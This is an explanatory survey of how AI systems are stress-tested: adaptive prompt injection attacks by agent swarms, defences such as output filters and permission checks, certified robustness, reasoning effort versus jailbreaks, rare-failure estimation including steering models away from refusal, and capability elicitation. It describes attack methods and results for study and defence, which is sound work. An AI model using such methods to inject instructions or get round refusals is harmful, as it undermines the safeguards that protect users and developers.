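Training has made some models much harder to attack. Kurakin, Karande and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, tested models on 100 tasks, each with a hidden instruction to take an unrelated and usually harmless action. They switched off the protections outside the Gemini models and had teams of AI agents search for wording that worked. Within 320 queries per task, the strongest attacker succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash on 99 tasks but against Gemini 4 Argon on only 34.

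The same experiment shows how much a result depends on the attacker. Gemini 4 Argon resisted on every task when three weaker Gemini models attacked it with up to 150 queries per task. When the attacker was also Gemini 4 Argon, it resisted on 87% of tasks at 150 queries and 66% at 320. A tester with only the weaker models would have reported a perfect score. The agents also did much of the adapting that Tramèr and colleagues had thought impossible to automate.

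Some defences instead place fixed rules outside the model. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes an adaptive attacker that made over 20,000 attempts to extract secrets from nine set-ups. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. A filter written in ordinary program code checked each reply before delivery and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. It protects only against the leaks it checks for, but those are easier to specify than "malicious text".

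Progent, another defence of this type, checks each action an agent tries to take against a set of permissions. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) found in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* that it cut the success rate of standard attacks from 25.8% to 4.2%. An adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the team wrote only one adaptive attack, and its disguise may have made it less persuasive to the agent. They tested a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which completed 45% of its tasks under attack without Progent and 27% with it. Their company, LaunchSafe, also builds security tools of this kind.

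### Proving that no small change matters

None of these tests can rule out an attack that nobody has tried, but a proof sometimes can. For example, the simple classifier adds up 1,000 weighted inputs and answers "stop sign" if the total is above zero. The worst allowed change lowers the total by 0.5, so no allowed change can alter the answer for a picture with a total of 0.6, and there is no need to search for an attack.

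Formal verification extends this reasoning to neural networks. One method calculates the range of values each unit could take, layer by layer, and checks whether a wrong label could score higher than the correct one. The ranges are often too wide because the calculation ignores how units' values depend on each other. If one unit has a value a between −1 and 1 and another has −a, their sum is always zero, but adding the two ranges gives −2 to 2. A failed proof therefore doesn't mean that an attack exists. Exact methods avoid this problem but quickly become too slow as networks grow. Shi and colleagues wrote in 2025 that formal worst-case guarantees had been achieved only for small models in toy settings.

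Randomised smoothing can handle larger image classifiers because it needs only their outputs. It gives a guarantee for a new classifier built around the original one:

1. Make many copies of the picture and add random, normally distributed noise to every pixel value. The noise level σ is the standard deviation.
2. Run the original classifier on each copy.
3. Answer with the most common label.

If p is the probability that a noisy copy gets the top label, and p is more than one half, no change with a Euclidean distance below this radius can alter the answer:

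- radius = σ × Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal cumulative distribution function, so Φ⁻¹(0.99) = 2.326 means that 99% of the distribution lies below the point 2.326 standard deviations above its mean. With σ = 0.5 and p = 0.99, the radius is 0.5 × 2.326, or about 1.16.

The noisy copies form a cloud centred on the picture, and the attacker wants to move the centre until fewer than half of the copies get the label "stop". The worst case for the defender is a flat boundary straight across the attacker's path, with "stop" on the near side and another label on the far side. If 99% of the copies are on the near side, the boundary is 2.326 standard deviations from the centre, a distance of 1.16, so most copies still get the label "stop" until the centre has moved that far. With any other shape of boundary, the attacker has to move the centre at least as far.

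Testers don't know p, so they estimate it cautiously. If 100 noisy copies all get the same label, testers can be 99.9% confident that p is at least 0.933, which gives a radius of 0.75 at the same noise level. With 100,000 copies, the radius rises to 1.91, so using too few copies understates robustness.

### What a proof leaves out

The radius covers only small changes. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, changing one value from black to white moves the picture a distance of 1, and changing two moves it 1.41, which is more than the radius of 1.16. A sticker covering 20 by 20 pixels of a colour picture, and changing each of the 1,200 values there by 0.5, moves it 17.3, so the guarantee does not protect against the sticker attacker.

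The guarantee also means only that the answer stays the same, not that it is right. If the classifier reads a stop sign as "speed limit 50", the guarantee can apply to that wrong answer. Testers should therefore count only correct answers towards the lower bound. Each new picture needs its own calculation. More noise can increase the radius, but it also makes pictures harder to recognise. The proof does not cover tampering with the training data or the camera.

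Text has no useful equivalent of Euclidean distance, so guarantees for language models usually concern what the surrounding program lets the model do. Narisetty and colleagues describe CaMeL, which tracks where data came from and controls which actions can use it. Under attack, it completed 77% of the tasks in a benchmark, compared with 84% for an undefended system, and no injection within its threat model succeeded. Its developers demonstrated two indirect ways information could still leak, and they did not try to stop attacks that only produce a misleading summary. In the tests of *Composable Trust for Language Models*, none of 12 attempts to get an unauthorised action approved succeeded. Twelve attempts alone would be little evidence, but this guarantee rests on a proof, and the tests check that the working system matches it.

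### Does more computing at answer time help?

Randomised smoothing and reasoning models both use extra computing for each answer. Smoothing has to suit a particular kind of change, but a model can reason for longer without knowing anything about the attack. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to fool. In one task, the models had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore any text between two markers. The attacker used that text to try to make them answer 42. For a fixed amount of attacking effort, the attacker's success rate tended towards zero as the models reasoned for longer. The same happened with instructions hidden in web pages.

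Longer reasoning did little to stop people from getting harmful information when the rules were open to interpretation. Attackers could often find a version of the request that didn't clearly break a rule, and more thinking doesn't settle what the rule should be. Forty human testers needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest of five reasoning levels and 22.6 at the highest. They needed about 16 at each of the three levels in between, so the improvement was not steady.

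*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar pattern in open models. When the reasoning limit was raised from 100 to 16,000 tokens, the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored rose from about 35% to about 75%. The models refused harmful requests about as often as before.

The benefit can disappear if attackers can read the reasoning. Wu and colleagues point out that each extra token is another chance to reveal something harmful. If each token had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of doing so, the risk would be 1% over 100 tokens and 80% over 16,000. When the team scored the reasoning itself, one model's robustness to prompt injection fell from about 90% to below 20%. The lower score doesn't always mean real harm, since a model can mention an injected instruction and then ignore it. But visible reasoning can also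 help an attacker improve the next attempt. In Kurakin and colleagues' tests, Gemini 3.8 Flash resisted one attacker on 73% of tasks when its reasoning was hidden and 61% when it was visible.

Reasoning is a weaker defense against altered images. McDonald, Lei and colleagues (2025) note in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* that such images still fooled a version of o1 39% of the time at the highest reasoning level shown. They suspected that extra computing helps only if training has already made a model somewhat robust. To test this, they added an instruction to trust the text over the image and repeated it up to five times. The average number of steps needed to fool a model trained to resist attacks rose from 25.4 to 63.2, compared with a rise from 6.2 to 7.4 for an ordinary model. Most of the trained model's gain came from having the instruction at all, since stating it once raised that model's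 average to 50.8.

Newer results on whether more reasoning effort makes models more robust are also mixed. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested harmful requests that were split into pieces and scattered through long texts. The share of safe responses rose from 27.0% at low reasoning effort to 64.6% at medium and 80.4% at high. But in *Climbing the Hill* (2026), raising GPT-5.6-Terra's effort from low to high cut the success rate of single injection attempts only from 19.4% to 17.6%. The attacker in that test had trained against the model, which may explain why extra reasoning helped so little.

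### How much should the attacker be able to spend?

Nasr and colleagues assume an attacker with a lot of computing power, because they want to know whether a defence works, not how long it takes to break. They distinguish defences that, like good encryption, would take more computing power to break than anyone has from those that can be broken in a few days on ordinary hardware.

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, object that real attackers have limited resources and will give up if an attack takes more than it is worth. If an attack succeeds against one model on the first attempt and against another on the tenth, a test that allows ten attempts counts both models as complete failures. They propose plotting the success rate against the computing the attacker uses. A gradient attack needed 20 times as much computing to reach a 50% success rate on a 7-billion-parameter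 model as on a 0.5-billion-parameter one. For ready-made prompt templates, the ratio was only 2.8. The templates also needed less computing than the gradient attack on both models, so a sensible attacker would choose them and the larger model's advantage would be much smaller.

Stating a budget also makes a robustness claim testable. Another team can check whether Gemini 4 Argon resists a given attacker on 66% of tasks within 320 queries, but no number of failed attacks could confirm that it resists every attacker. However, testers may choose a budget that makes the model look more robust than it is. Narisetty and colleagues cite results for Claude Opus 4.5 in which attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. Any one of these figures would be misleading without the others. Attackers can also share a successful prompt, so only one of them may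 need to use the queries required to find it.

Testers who want a strong attacker should therefore set a high budget, state it, and report results as the attacker uses it. They should also say when the budget was too small for a proper attempt. For example, *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) identifies the one defence that its researchers could not attack adaptively with the resources they had.

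## How are rare failures found, and how likely are they?

An attack search can show that a failing input exists, but not how often a model will fail in use. Ordinary testing can't show this either when failures are rare, because a test of realistic size may not contain any. Testers can learn more by steering a simulation towards failure, by sampling from a model that fails more often and correcting for the difference, or by extrapolating from the inputs that came closest to failing.

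### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model completes 1,000 independent test runs without a failure. If it fails with probability p on each run, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^1000, which is the model's pass^k for k = 1,000. With p = 0.3%, that chance is about 5%. A tester can therefore rule out failure rates above 0.3% with 95% confidence, but not lower ones. Over ten million uses, a rate of 0.3% would mean 30,000 failures.

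In general, n runs without a failure leave room for a rate of about 3/n, so ruling out one failure in a million takes about three million clean runs. Estimating a rate takes more runs than ruling one out. In n runs the tester expects np failures, and for rare failures this count typically varies by about √(np). The relative standard error of the estimate is therefore

- √(np) / np = 1 / √(np)

To estimate a failure rate from random runs with a relative standard error of 10%, a tester needs to see about 100 failures. If the model fails once in 10,000 runs, that takes about a million runs.

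A language model may fail on a request only rarely, because its answers vary from run to run. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, sent five small models 313 requests that the models should refuse. When each model gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B each gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests. The team then drew 10,000 answers to each request, with the usual randomness. Llama gave at least one harmful answer to 74.0% of the requests and Qwen to 63.9%. The single-answer test had missed most of the requests on which the models could fail, and it had not shown that Llama could fail on more of them than Qwen.

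### Searching for the likeliest path to failure

If testers can simulate a system's surroundings, they can make failures happen more often. But almost any system fails when conditions are bad enough. An oncoming driver can swerve across the road at the last moment, and no self-driving car could avoid the crash. A search for any failure at all may return many cases like this. Adaptive stress testing, which Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) describe in *Adaptive Stress Testing*, looks for the most likely sequence of events that ends in failure. It works in a loop:

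1. A simulator runs the system in its surroundings, one time step at a time.
2. At each step, a learning program chooses the disturbances, such as a gust of wind, a sensor error or a pedestrian's change of pace.
3. The simulator reports how probable those disturbances were and whether the system has failed. If the run ends without a failure, it also reports how close the system came to one.
4. The learner receives a reward and uses it to choose better disturbances in later runs.

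The reward has three parts:

- if the run ends in a failure, a fixed reward
- if the run ends without one, minus the miss distance, such as the smallest gap between two aircraft
- at every earlier step, the logarithm of the probability of the chosen disturbance

The logarithms steer the learner toward likely paths, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities. For example, three disturbances with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 have a joint probability of 0.01. The natural logarithms of the three probabilities, −0.69, −1.61 and −2.30, add up to −4.61, which is the logarithm of 0.01. Among paths that end in failure, the one with the highest total reward is therefore the most probable. The fixed reward must be large enough that even an unlikely failure scores better than a likely run without one. The miss distance helps the learner before it has found any failure, because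 a near miss scores better than a run that was never dangerous.

### Near collisions between aircraft

Lee and colleagues used this method on prototypes of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. They defined a near collision as two aircraft coming within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Because the US Federal Aviation Administration had supplied ACAS X as a finished program with its internal state hidden, the learner chose seeds for the simulator's random number generator. Replaying the same seeds reproduced the same encounter, so the learner could return to a promising moment and try another continuation.

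The search found near collisions in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and in 25 of 100 encounters between three. In a separate comparison on two-aircraft encounters, random simulation with the same computing time found none. The 18% is the search's success rate, not a collision risk, because the team chose starting positions likely to lead to conflict and the learner then steered the simulations toward near collisions.

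The individual cases were more useful to the developers than the count. In several, the two aircraft crossed in altitude during the five seconds that the simulated pilots took to respond, so the aircraft told to climb was by then the lower one and climbed towards the other. In some three-aircraft encounters, all three were told to climb at the same rate, which did nothing to separate them. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, and in rare cases each of the three receives conflicting messages from the other two. The developers already knew of this problem and were working on it.

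In other, less informative cases, simulated pilots first manoeuvred against the instruction or suddenly accelerated towards an aircraft they were about to pass. Real pilots rarely fly like this, and the simulator left out the earlier alerts that warn them of nearby traffic. Lee and colleagues concluded that such near collisions are even rarer than their model predicted. The method finds the most likely failure according to the simulator's probabilities, so an error in those probabilities can lead the search to the wrong case.

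### Where one system fails and another does not

Developers replacing an old system also want to know whether the new one fails in situations the old one handled safely. To test this, Lee and colleagues ran two simulators in parallel with the same seeds, one with ACAS X and the other with its predecessor, TCAS. They rewarded the learner for a near collision in the first simulator and penalised it for one in the second. They searched 2,700 encounters and kept the ten highest-reward paths from each, 27,000 in total. In 28 of these paths, only ACAS X had a near collision. When they swapped the systems, they found 39 paths in which only TCAS had one.

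The counts suggest that ACAS X is safer, but the ratio of 39 to 28 doesn't measure how much safer. The 28 paths came from only ten starting encounters, so many may be close variants, and both counts depend on how well the learner searched. Plain simulation measures the difference better when testers can run enough simulations. In one set of about 75 million simulated encounters, the near-collision rate was 0.044% with TCAS and 0.036% with ACAS X.

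The paired search helps explain the remaining failures. ACAS X tends to alert pilots later, which reduces unnecessary alerts but leaves less time when an aircraft is climbing or descending very fast. Its designers can't remove all of these failures without causing more alerts in harmless encounters.

### A self-driving car at a crosswalk

In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) applied the method to a simulated car approaching a pedestrian crossing. The learner controlled the pedestrians' acceleration and the errors in the car's sensors. The team compared tree search, which the aircraft tests had used, with deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns to choose the disturbances. Both found collisions in all three scenarios.

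| Scenario | Simulator steps, tree search | Simulator steps, deep reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| One pedestrian, starting 2 metres from the middle of the nearest lane | 491 million | 0.8 million |
| One pedestrian, starting 4 metres from the middle of the nearest lane | 1.85 million | 0.8 million |
| Two pedestrians, from opposite sides | 1,610 million | 1 million |

Koren and colleagues report that deep reinforcement learning needed less than 1% as many steps as tree search to find a collision, but this is true only in their first and third scenarios. In the second, it needed 43% as many. They multiplied the average step count for tree search by 100 before comparing, to represent the repeated runs that a tester would need for confidence in the result. A single tree search in the second scenario took about 18,500 steps to find a collision, while deep reinforcement learning took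 0.8 million. The stronger argument for deep reinforcement learning is that it found a more probable collision than tree search did in every scenario.

In the first and third scenarios, the pedestrian caused the collision, so the car's designers had nothing to fix. In the second, the car was at fault because it ignored pedestrians until they stepped into the road. The team deliberately used a simple driving program, so the results don't describe real self-driving cars, but they show that testers must define failure carefully. If testers count every collision as a failure, they include some that no driving program could prevent. To count only collisions that are the car's fault, they need a formal rule for assigning blame.

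*The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (Koren, Corso and Kochenderfer, 2020) points out that the probability of the most likely failure limits how likely any other failure can be. That limit applies to each failure path separately, so the overall risk can be much higher. If the most likely path has a probability of one in a billion and a million other paths are about equally likely, the system fails about once in a thousand runs. The limit also holds only if the learner has found the most likely path overall. If it settles on a path that is only more likely than its close variants, the tester will underestimate how likely failures are.

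### Sampling from a model that fails more often

To estimate the total failure rate, testers can use importance sampling. They sample from an altered model that fails more often, then give each failure a weight that corrects for the alteration. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model gives answer x, and Q(x) the probability that the altered model gives it. Let h(x) be 1 if x is a failure and 0 if it is not. Then

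- failure rate = sum over all x of P(x) × h(x)
- = sum over all x of Q(x) × [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x)

The second line multiplies and divides each term by Q(x), which changes nothing. But it is now the average of [P(x) / Q(x)] × h(x) over answers from the altered model. The tester can therefore draw k answers from that model and calculate

- estimate = (1/k) × the sum of P(x) / Q(x) over the answers that are failures

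With a language model, the tester can calculate both probabilities by multiplying the probabilities of an answer's successive tokens.

Suppose only one answer counts as a failure. The original model gives it once in 10,000 runs and the altered model gives it half the time, so the failing answer gets a weight of 0.0001 / 0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 runs of the altered model, the tester sees about 250 failures, and the estimated failure rate is 250 × 0.0002 / 500 = 0.0001. Its standard error is about 4.5% of the true rate. Plain sampling would need about five million runs to be as precise.

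The altered model must also be able to produce every kind of failure the original can. Suppose the original has two failing answers, each with a probability of 0.00005, and the altered model gives the first answer half the time but the second only once in 100,000 runs. A sample of 500 will almost certainly miss the second answer, so the tester will report about half the true rate with no sign that anything is wrong. If a sample does include it, that answer has a weight of 5, and the estimate is about 100 times too high. Over many samples the estimates average to the true rate, but in this case nearly every one is too low.

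### Testing importance sampling on language models

To build their altered models, Angell and colleagues compared a model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests. The difference gave them a direction associated with refusing. Partly removing that direction while the model wrote made it refuse less often. Removing more of it produced more failures but also made the altered model less like the original, so the weights varied more. The team therefore tried different strengths, mixed in some of the original model, and in some settings switched back to it after the first few tokens. They used a tenth of the requests to choose one combination of settings for each model.

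With 500 samples per request, the team could estimate failure rates of around one in 10,000. Overall, their estimates matched those from plain sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The method also worked for harmless prompts that might lead a model to flatter the user or invent facts, and it saved the most samples where these faults were rarest.

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 plain samples, so the agreement is better evidence for failure rates of one in 1,000 than for one in 10,000. A failure with a rate of one in 10,000 appears once on average in that many samples. They also left out requests for which the plain samples contained no failure. Even ten failures in 10,000 samples are compatible with true rates from about 0.05% to 0.18%.

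A language model judged which answers were failures, and its mistakes matter more as real failures become rarer. If a model fails once in 10,000 answers and the judge wrongly flags one good answer in 1,000, the estimated rate will be about 11 in 10,000. More samples would make this estimate more precise but would not correct the error. Testers can have people check the flagged answers, but people also need to check some of the unflagged answers for failures that the judge missed.

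Each estimate also applies to one exact wording. The team had another model reword 309 of the requests in 25 ways each, without trying to get past the safeguards. Rewording often changed the failure rate by several orders of magnitude. For one request, Phi-4's estimated rate rose from about one in a million to 19% under the worst rewording.

### Following the promising runs

Importance sampling needs a good altered model, and building one usually requires access to the original model's parameters. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026), in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, avoid the altered model by sampling every token from the original. They generate many answers in parallel, pausing at set points to group the partial answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. They then copy answers in the promising groups and drop some from the others, adjusting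 the answers' weights so that each group's total weight stays the same.

Suppose there are 100 partial answers, each with a weight of 0.01, and only four look likely to fail. Those four have a total weight of 0.04, and the other 96 have 0.96. The program resamples each group to 50 answers, so each answer in the likely-to-fail group gets a weight of 0.04 / 50 = 0.0008 and each answer in the other group gets 0.96 / 50 = 0.0192. If ten answers in the likely-to-fail group and none in the other end in failure, the estimated failure rate is 10 × 0.0008 = 0.8%.

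Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is right on average however the program groups the answers. Poor grouping makes individual estimates vary more, and a run in which no answer fails still gives an estimate of zero. In practice, the team used the model's internal activity to recognise promising answers, so testers still need access to the model's internals. Testers can change the definition of failure afterwards and reuse the same answers. This is harder with importance sampling, because an altered model built to produce one kind of failure may rarely produce the newly defined kind.

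Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, need only prompts and responses. They studied a harmless but expensive fault, responses that run on for thousands of tokens. Their method, RareTrap, splits one rare event into a chain of more common ones:

1. Generate 1,000 random prompts and record the length of each response.
2. Keep the 100 prompts with the longest responses, and use the shortest of those responses as a threshold.
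3. Make small random changes to these prompts, rejecting any change that takes the response below the threshold, until there are 1,000 prompts again.
4. Repeat until at least a tenth of the prompts produce responses of the target length.

For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens. About a tenth of the prompts at each stage passed the threshold, and 33.5% of the last group reached the target of 20,000 tokens. The estimated rate is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 0.034%. The estimate took 3,700 runs, and plain sampling would have found about one such response in the same number of runs. For GPT-5.4 at its highest effort setting, the estimated rate was 1.3%, from 1,900 runs.

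These figures don't show how often either model runs on in normal use. The program picked 40-token prompts with the help of a second model's vocabulary, and replacing that model changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100. The two tested models also ran at different effort settings, and a safety filter blocked 73% of the random prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Eshra and colleagues therefore treat their results as controlled comparisons. In four cases with open models, RareTrap's average estimate agreed with plain sampling, but they make no claim about its accuracy at much lower rates.

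### What happens when nobody can check the estimate

The methods are most useful when failures are too rare for plain sampling to measure, but that rarity also makes the estimates hard to check. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) addresses this problem by using very small models, with one, two or four layers. It estimates how often a random input makes a given token the model's top choice, for tokens with rates between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The reference rates came from earlier work that ran about 4.3 billion inputs through each model. Even so, a token with a rate of one in a billion would have been the top choice only about four times.

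Importance sampling over inputs often found no input that produced the rarest tokens, so it estimated their probability as zero. Another method recombined parts of the network's internal activity as if they were independent, and its estimates were usually too high. Parulekar and Liu's own method, which also splits a rare event into stages, was closer on average, but its errors varied more from token to token.

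The new method usually came first when the scoring penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally, but the method that overestimated did better when underestimates were penalized much more heavily. A developer deciding whether a dangerous fault needs more work may reasonably prefer the method that overestimates. With either method, an estimate of zero may mean only that the search failed.

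### Forecasting from the worst queries in a test

A test set of 1,000 queries is unlikely to contain the worst query that a deployed model will receive among 100,000. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use the highest failure probabilities in the test set to forecast higher ones. They first measure each query's failure probability p, for example by drawing many answers to it. They then convert it to a score:

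- s = −ln(−ln p)

The score rises with p and can take any value, while p itself has to stay between 0 and 1. Their main assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with unusually large values. For many kinds of data, the highest values follow a Gumbel distribution, whose upper tail shrinks exponentially. Far enough into the tail, the share of queries with a score above s then satisfies

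- ln(share above s) = a × s + b

where a is negative. The top 1-in-n query is the one whose score only a share 1/n of queries exceed. Since ln(1/n) = −ln n, its score s(n) satisfies

- −ln n = a × s(n) + b
- s(n) = −(ln n + b) / a

The version of this formula printed in the paper has the wrong sign in front of b. Converting the score back gives the forecast:

- p(n) = exp(−exp(−s(n)))

For example, suppose the top 1-in-100 query has a measured failure probability of 0.1% and the top 1-in-1,000 query has one of 1%, so −ln p is 6.91 and 4.61, respectively. Because s follows a straight line, each tenfold increase in n multiplies −ln p by the same factor, here 4.61 / 6.91 = 2/3.

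| Query | −ln p | Failure probability |
|---|---|---|
| Top 1 in 100 | 6.91 | 0.1% (measured) |
| Top 1 in 1,000 | 4.61 | 1% (measured) |
| Top 1 in 10,000 | 3.07 | 4.6% (forecast) |
| Top 1 in 100,000 | 2.05 | 13% (forecast) |

Continuing the tenfold rise would give 10% and then an implausible 100%. But the forecast is sensitive to the measured points. If the top 1-in-1,000 query failed 0.5% of the time instead of 1%, the last forecast would be 4.4%. If it failed 2% of the time, the last forecast would be 29%. Jones and colleagues fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test set, so one unusual query among those ten can considerably change the forecast.

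### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 other queries. A failure was an answer that the model should have withheld. For comparison, they fitted a bell curve to the scores of all the test queries. They call this the log-normal method.

| Measure | Gumbel-tail method | Log-normal method |
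|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

Forecasts that are too low are more dangerous than those that are too high because they make a model look safer than it is, so the Gumbel-tail method's advantage in the second row matters. Its forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. But its average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50, so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. In absolute terms, the errors averaged under two percentage points because most of the probabilities were tiny.

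The probabilities were tiny partly because the team usually measured the chance of one exact sentence, which can be calculated without sampling any answers. A model can give the same information in many other words. In a smaller test, the team sampled 100 or 500 answers to each query and counted every answer that contained a key term. The average forecast error fell to a factor of about 1.5 (0.17 powers of ten). In 75% of cases, the forecasts correctly predicted whether the worst query would fail more than half the time. These results are closer to what a developer wants to know, but they cover only one model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Angell and colleagues' estimates, which take less computation, could make such tests practical on a larger scale.

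The forecasts can also guide a search for attacks. Jones and colleagues considered a tester who can buy many queries from a cheap attack-writing model or fewer from a better, more expensive one. Their forecast correctly identified the more successful option 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the option that was usually better. When the two options' true results differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecast was right 79% of the time.

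### When users or attackers change the queries

These forecasts assume that queries in deployment come from the same distribution as those in the test. A small change in use can greatly change the failure rate. Suppose the model fails 10% of the time on a kind of query that makes up one in 100,000 of the total. Those queries add one failure per million. If a new product raises their share to one in 100, they add 1,000 failures per million, although the model hasn't changed. Jones and colleagues' largest deployments were only about 1,000 times the size of the test sets, so their experiments do not test forecasts for billions of queries.

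A forecast for ordinary users doesn't cover attackers, who deliberately break its assumption. An attacker who finds a query that makes the model fail 0.1% of the time can send it 3,000 times and have a 95% chance of at least one failure. She can also keep rewording it, as in the case where Phi-4's failure rate rose to 19%. Developers need to test with adaptive attacks to estimate the risk from attackers.

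For ordinary use, developers can update the forecast by measuring failure probabilities on recent queries and refitting the line. Jones and colleagues suggest using the highest failure probability measured so far as a warning of how close a deployed model is to failing. This helps when usage changes gradually, but a sudden change can cause failures before the new queries appear in the data.

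## How do testers find the best a model can do?

A model may fail a task because it lacks the ability or because the test's setup kept it from using that ability. Elicitation means drawing out abilities a model already has, by changing its prompts, tools, harness or computing budget, or by training it further. Because testers can try only some setups, even a careful test usually gives a lower bound on what the model can do. But some methods can raise a score above what any real user would get.

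### Ways to draw out an ability

Elicitation should reveal an ability without supplying it. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, say a model has an ability if some reasonable prompt brings it out. Asking a model to translate French like a professional is reasonable, but pasting a French–English dictionary into the prompt is not.

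| Method | What the tester does | Who else could do it |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts | Adds worked examples, or asks the model to check its answer | Anyone |
| Tools | Lets the model run code or search the web | Anyone whose software offers the same tools |
| Harness | Keeps the model's notes, summarises old material, retries failed steps | Users of a good ready-made agent, or a programmer who builds one |
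| Token budget | Lets the model read and write more text in one attempt | Anyone who can pay for it |
| Repeated attempts | Runs the task many times and keeps the best result | Anyone who can recognise a right answer and undo the effects of wrong ones |
| Feedback | Tells the model whether its answer was right | Only people who can check answers, for example with software tests |
| Fine-tuning | Trains the model further on examples of the task | The developer, and anyone else with the access to train the model |

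On simple tests, the prompt now matters little. Epoch AI, a research group that runs many benchmarks, tried several prompts and temperatures with the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Average scores ranged from 74% to 80%, a difference that could be due to chance. The harness matters more for agents. On SWE-bench Verified, changing the harness shifted the score by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking.

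Faults in the connection to a model can also hide its abilities. Epoch AI found that, with one hosting company, the tester's choice of reasoning effort never reached the model, so all three settings performed the same. A tester who missed this might have concluded that extra reasoning doesn't help.

### How much does a larger budget help?

*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measures how scores rise with the token budget. The team, at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4 on five benchmarks. They also used earlier AISI results from two cybersecurity benchmarks, for a total of 12 models.

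On the five main benchmarks, all six models used the same simple harness, with three aids:

- a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt
- compaction, in which the model summarises the older part of its work once the text passes 130,000 tokens, so that it can continue within its memory limit
- up to 999 submissions per attempt, although the attempt ended early if the model kept giving essentially the same answer

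The team ran each task five times with feedback and five times without. With feedback, the model received either a right-or-wrong result or a point score after each submission. Without feedback, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved.

McFadyen and colleagues compared scores at their full budget with scores at the budget published tests typically allow, to see what the usual tests miss. Where typical budgets span a range, they measured the gain from the top of the range. The gains are averages over the six models and both feedback conditions.

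| Benchmark | Tasks | Typical budget (tokens) | Full budget (tokens) | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | 86 | 0.9–7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 100 | 0.5–16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 12 | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 100 | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
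| HealthBench Hard (medical questions) | 100 | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The FrontierMath gain is uncertain, because 11.7 points is between one and two problems out of 12, and the gain varied widely between models. On HealthBench, all six models stopped improving within the typical budget, although the full budget was over 600 times as large. They may not have reached their limit in medicine, because they had no tools for this benchmark, and McFadyen and colleagues note that the harness or the grading model may have held scores down.

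AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a blog post about the same research, reports a much larger gain for software, about 25% on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro, mainly because it starts from a budget of 1 million tokens, while the gains in the table start from 7.3 million and 16 million. On TerminalBench, going from 7.3 to 10 million tokens raises the budget by only 37%. If every 37% increase added the same number of points, a tenfold increase would add about 9 points.

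The figures may also be in different units. A rise from 40% to 50% is ten percentage points, but 25% in relative terms, and AISI doesn't state which it means. The blog post gives a gain of about 22% on Humanity's Last Exam with a budget of up to 5 million tokens. McFadyen and colleagues found a gain of only 11.9 points on that benchmark, even when they started from 64,000 tokens, so the blog post's percentages are probably relative. In either case, a tester who gives software agents 1 million tokens is likely to miss a good deal of what they can do, but raising the budget above 16 million on SWE-Bench Pro would add little.

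### Capability curves

A capability curve plots the share of attempts that have succeeded by the time the model has used a given number of tokens. To decide whether a curve is still rising when the test stops, McFadyen and colleagues estimate its slope at the full budget:

- slope = (score at full budget − score at half budget) / log₁₀ 2

The slope is the gain in percentage points for each tenfold increase in tokens. For example, if a model scores 60% at 5 million tokens and 63% at 10 million, the slope is 3 / log₁₀(2), or about 10 points. The team treats a slope below 1 as nearly flat.

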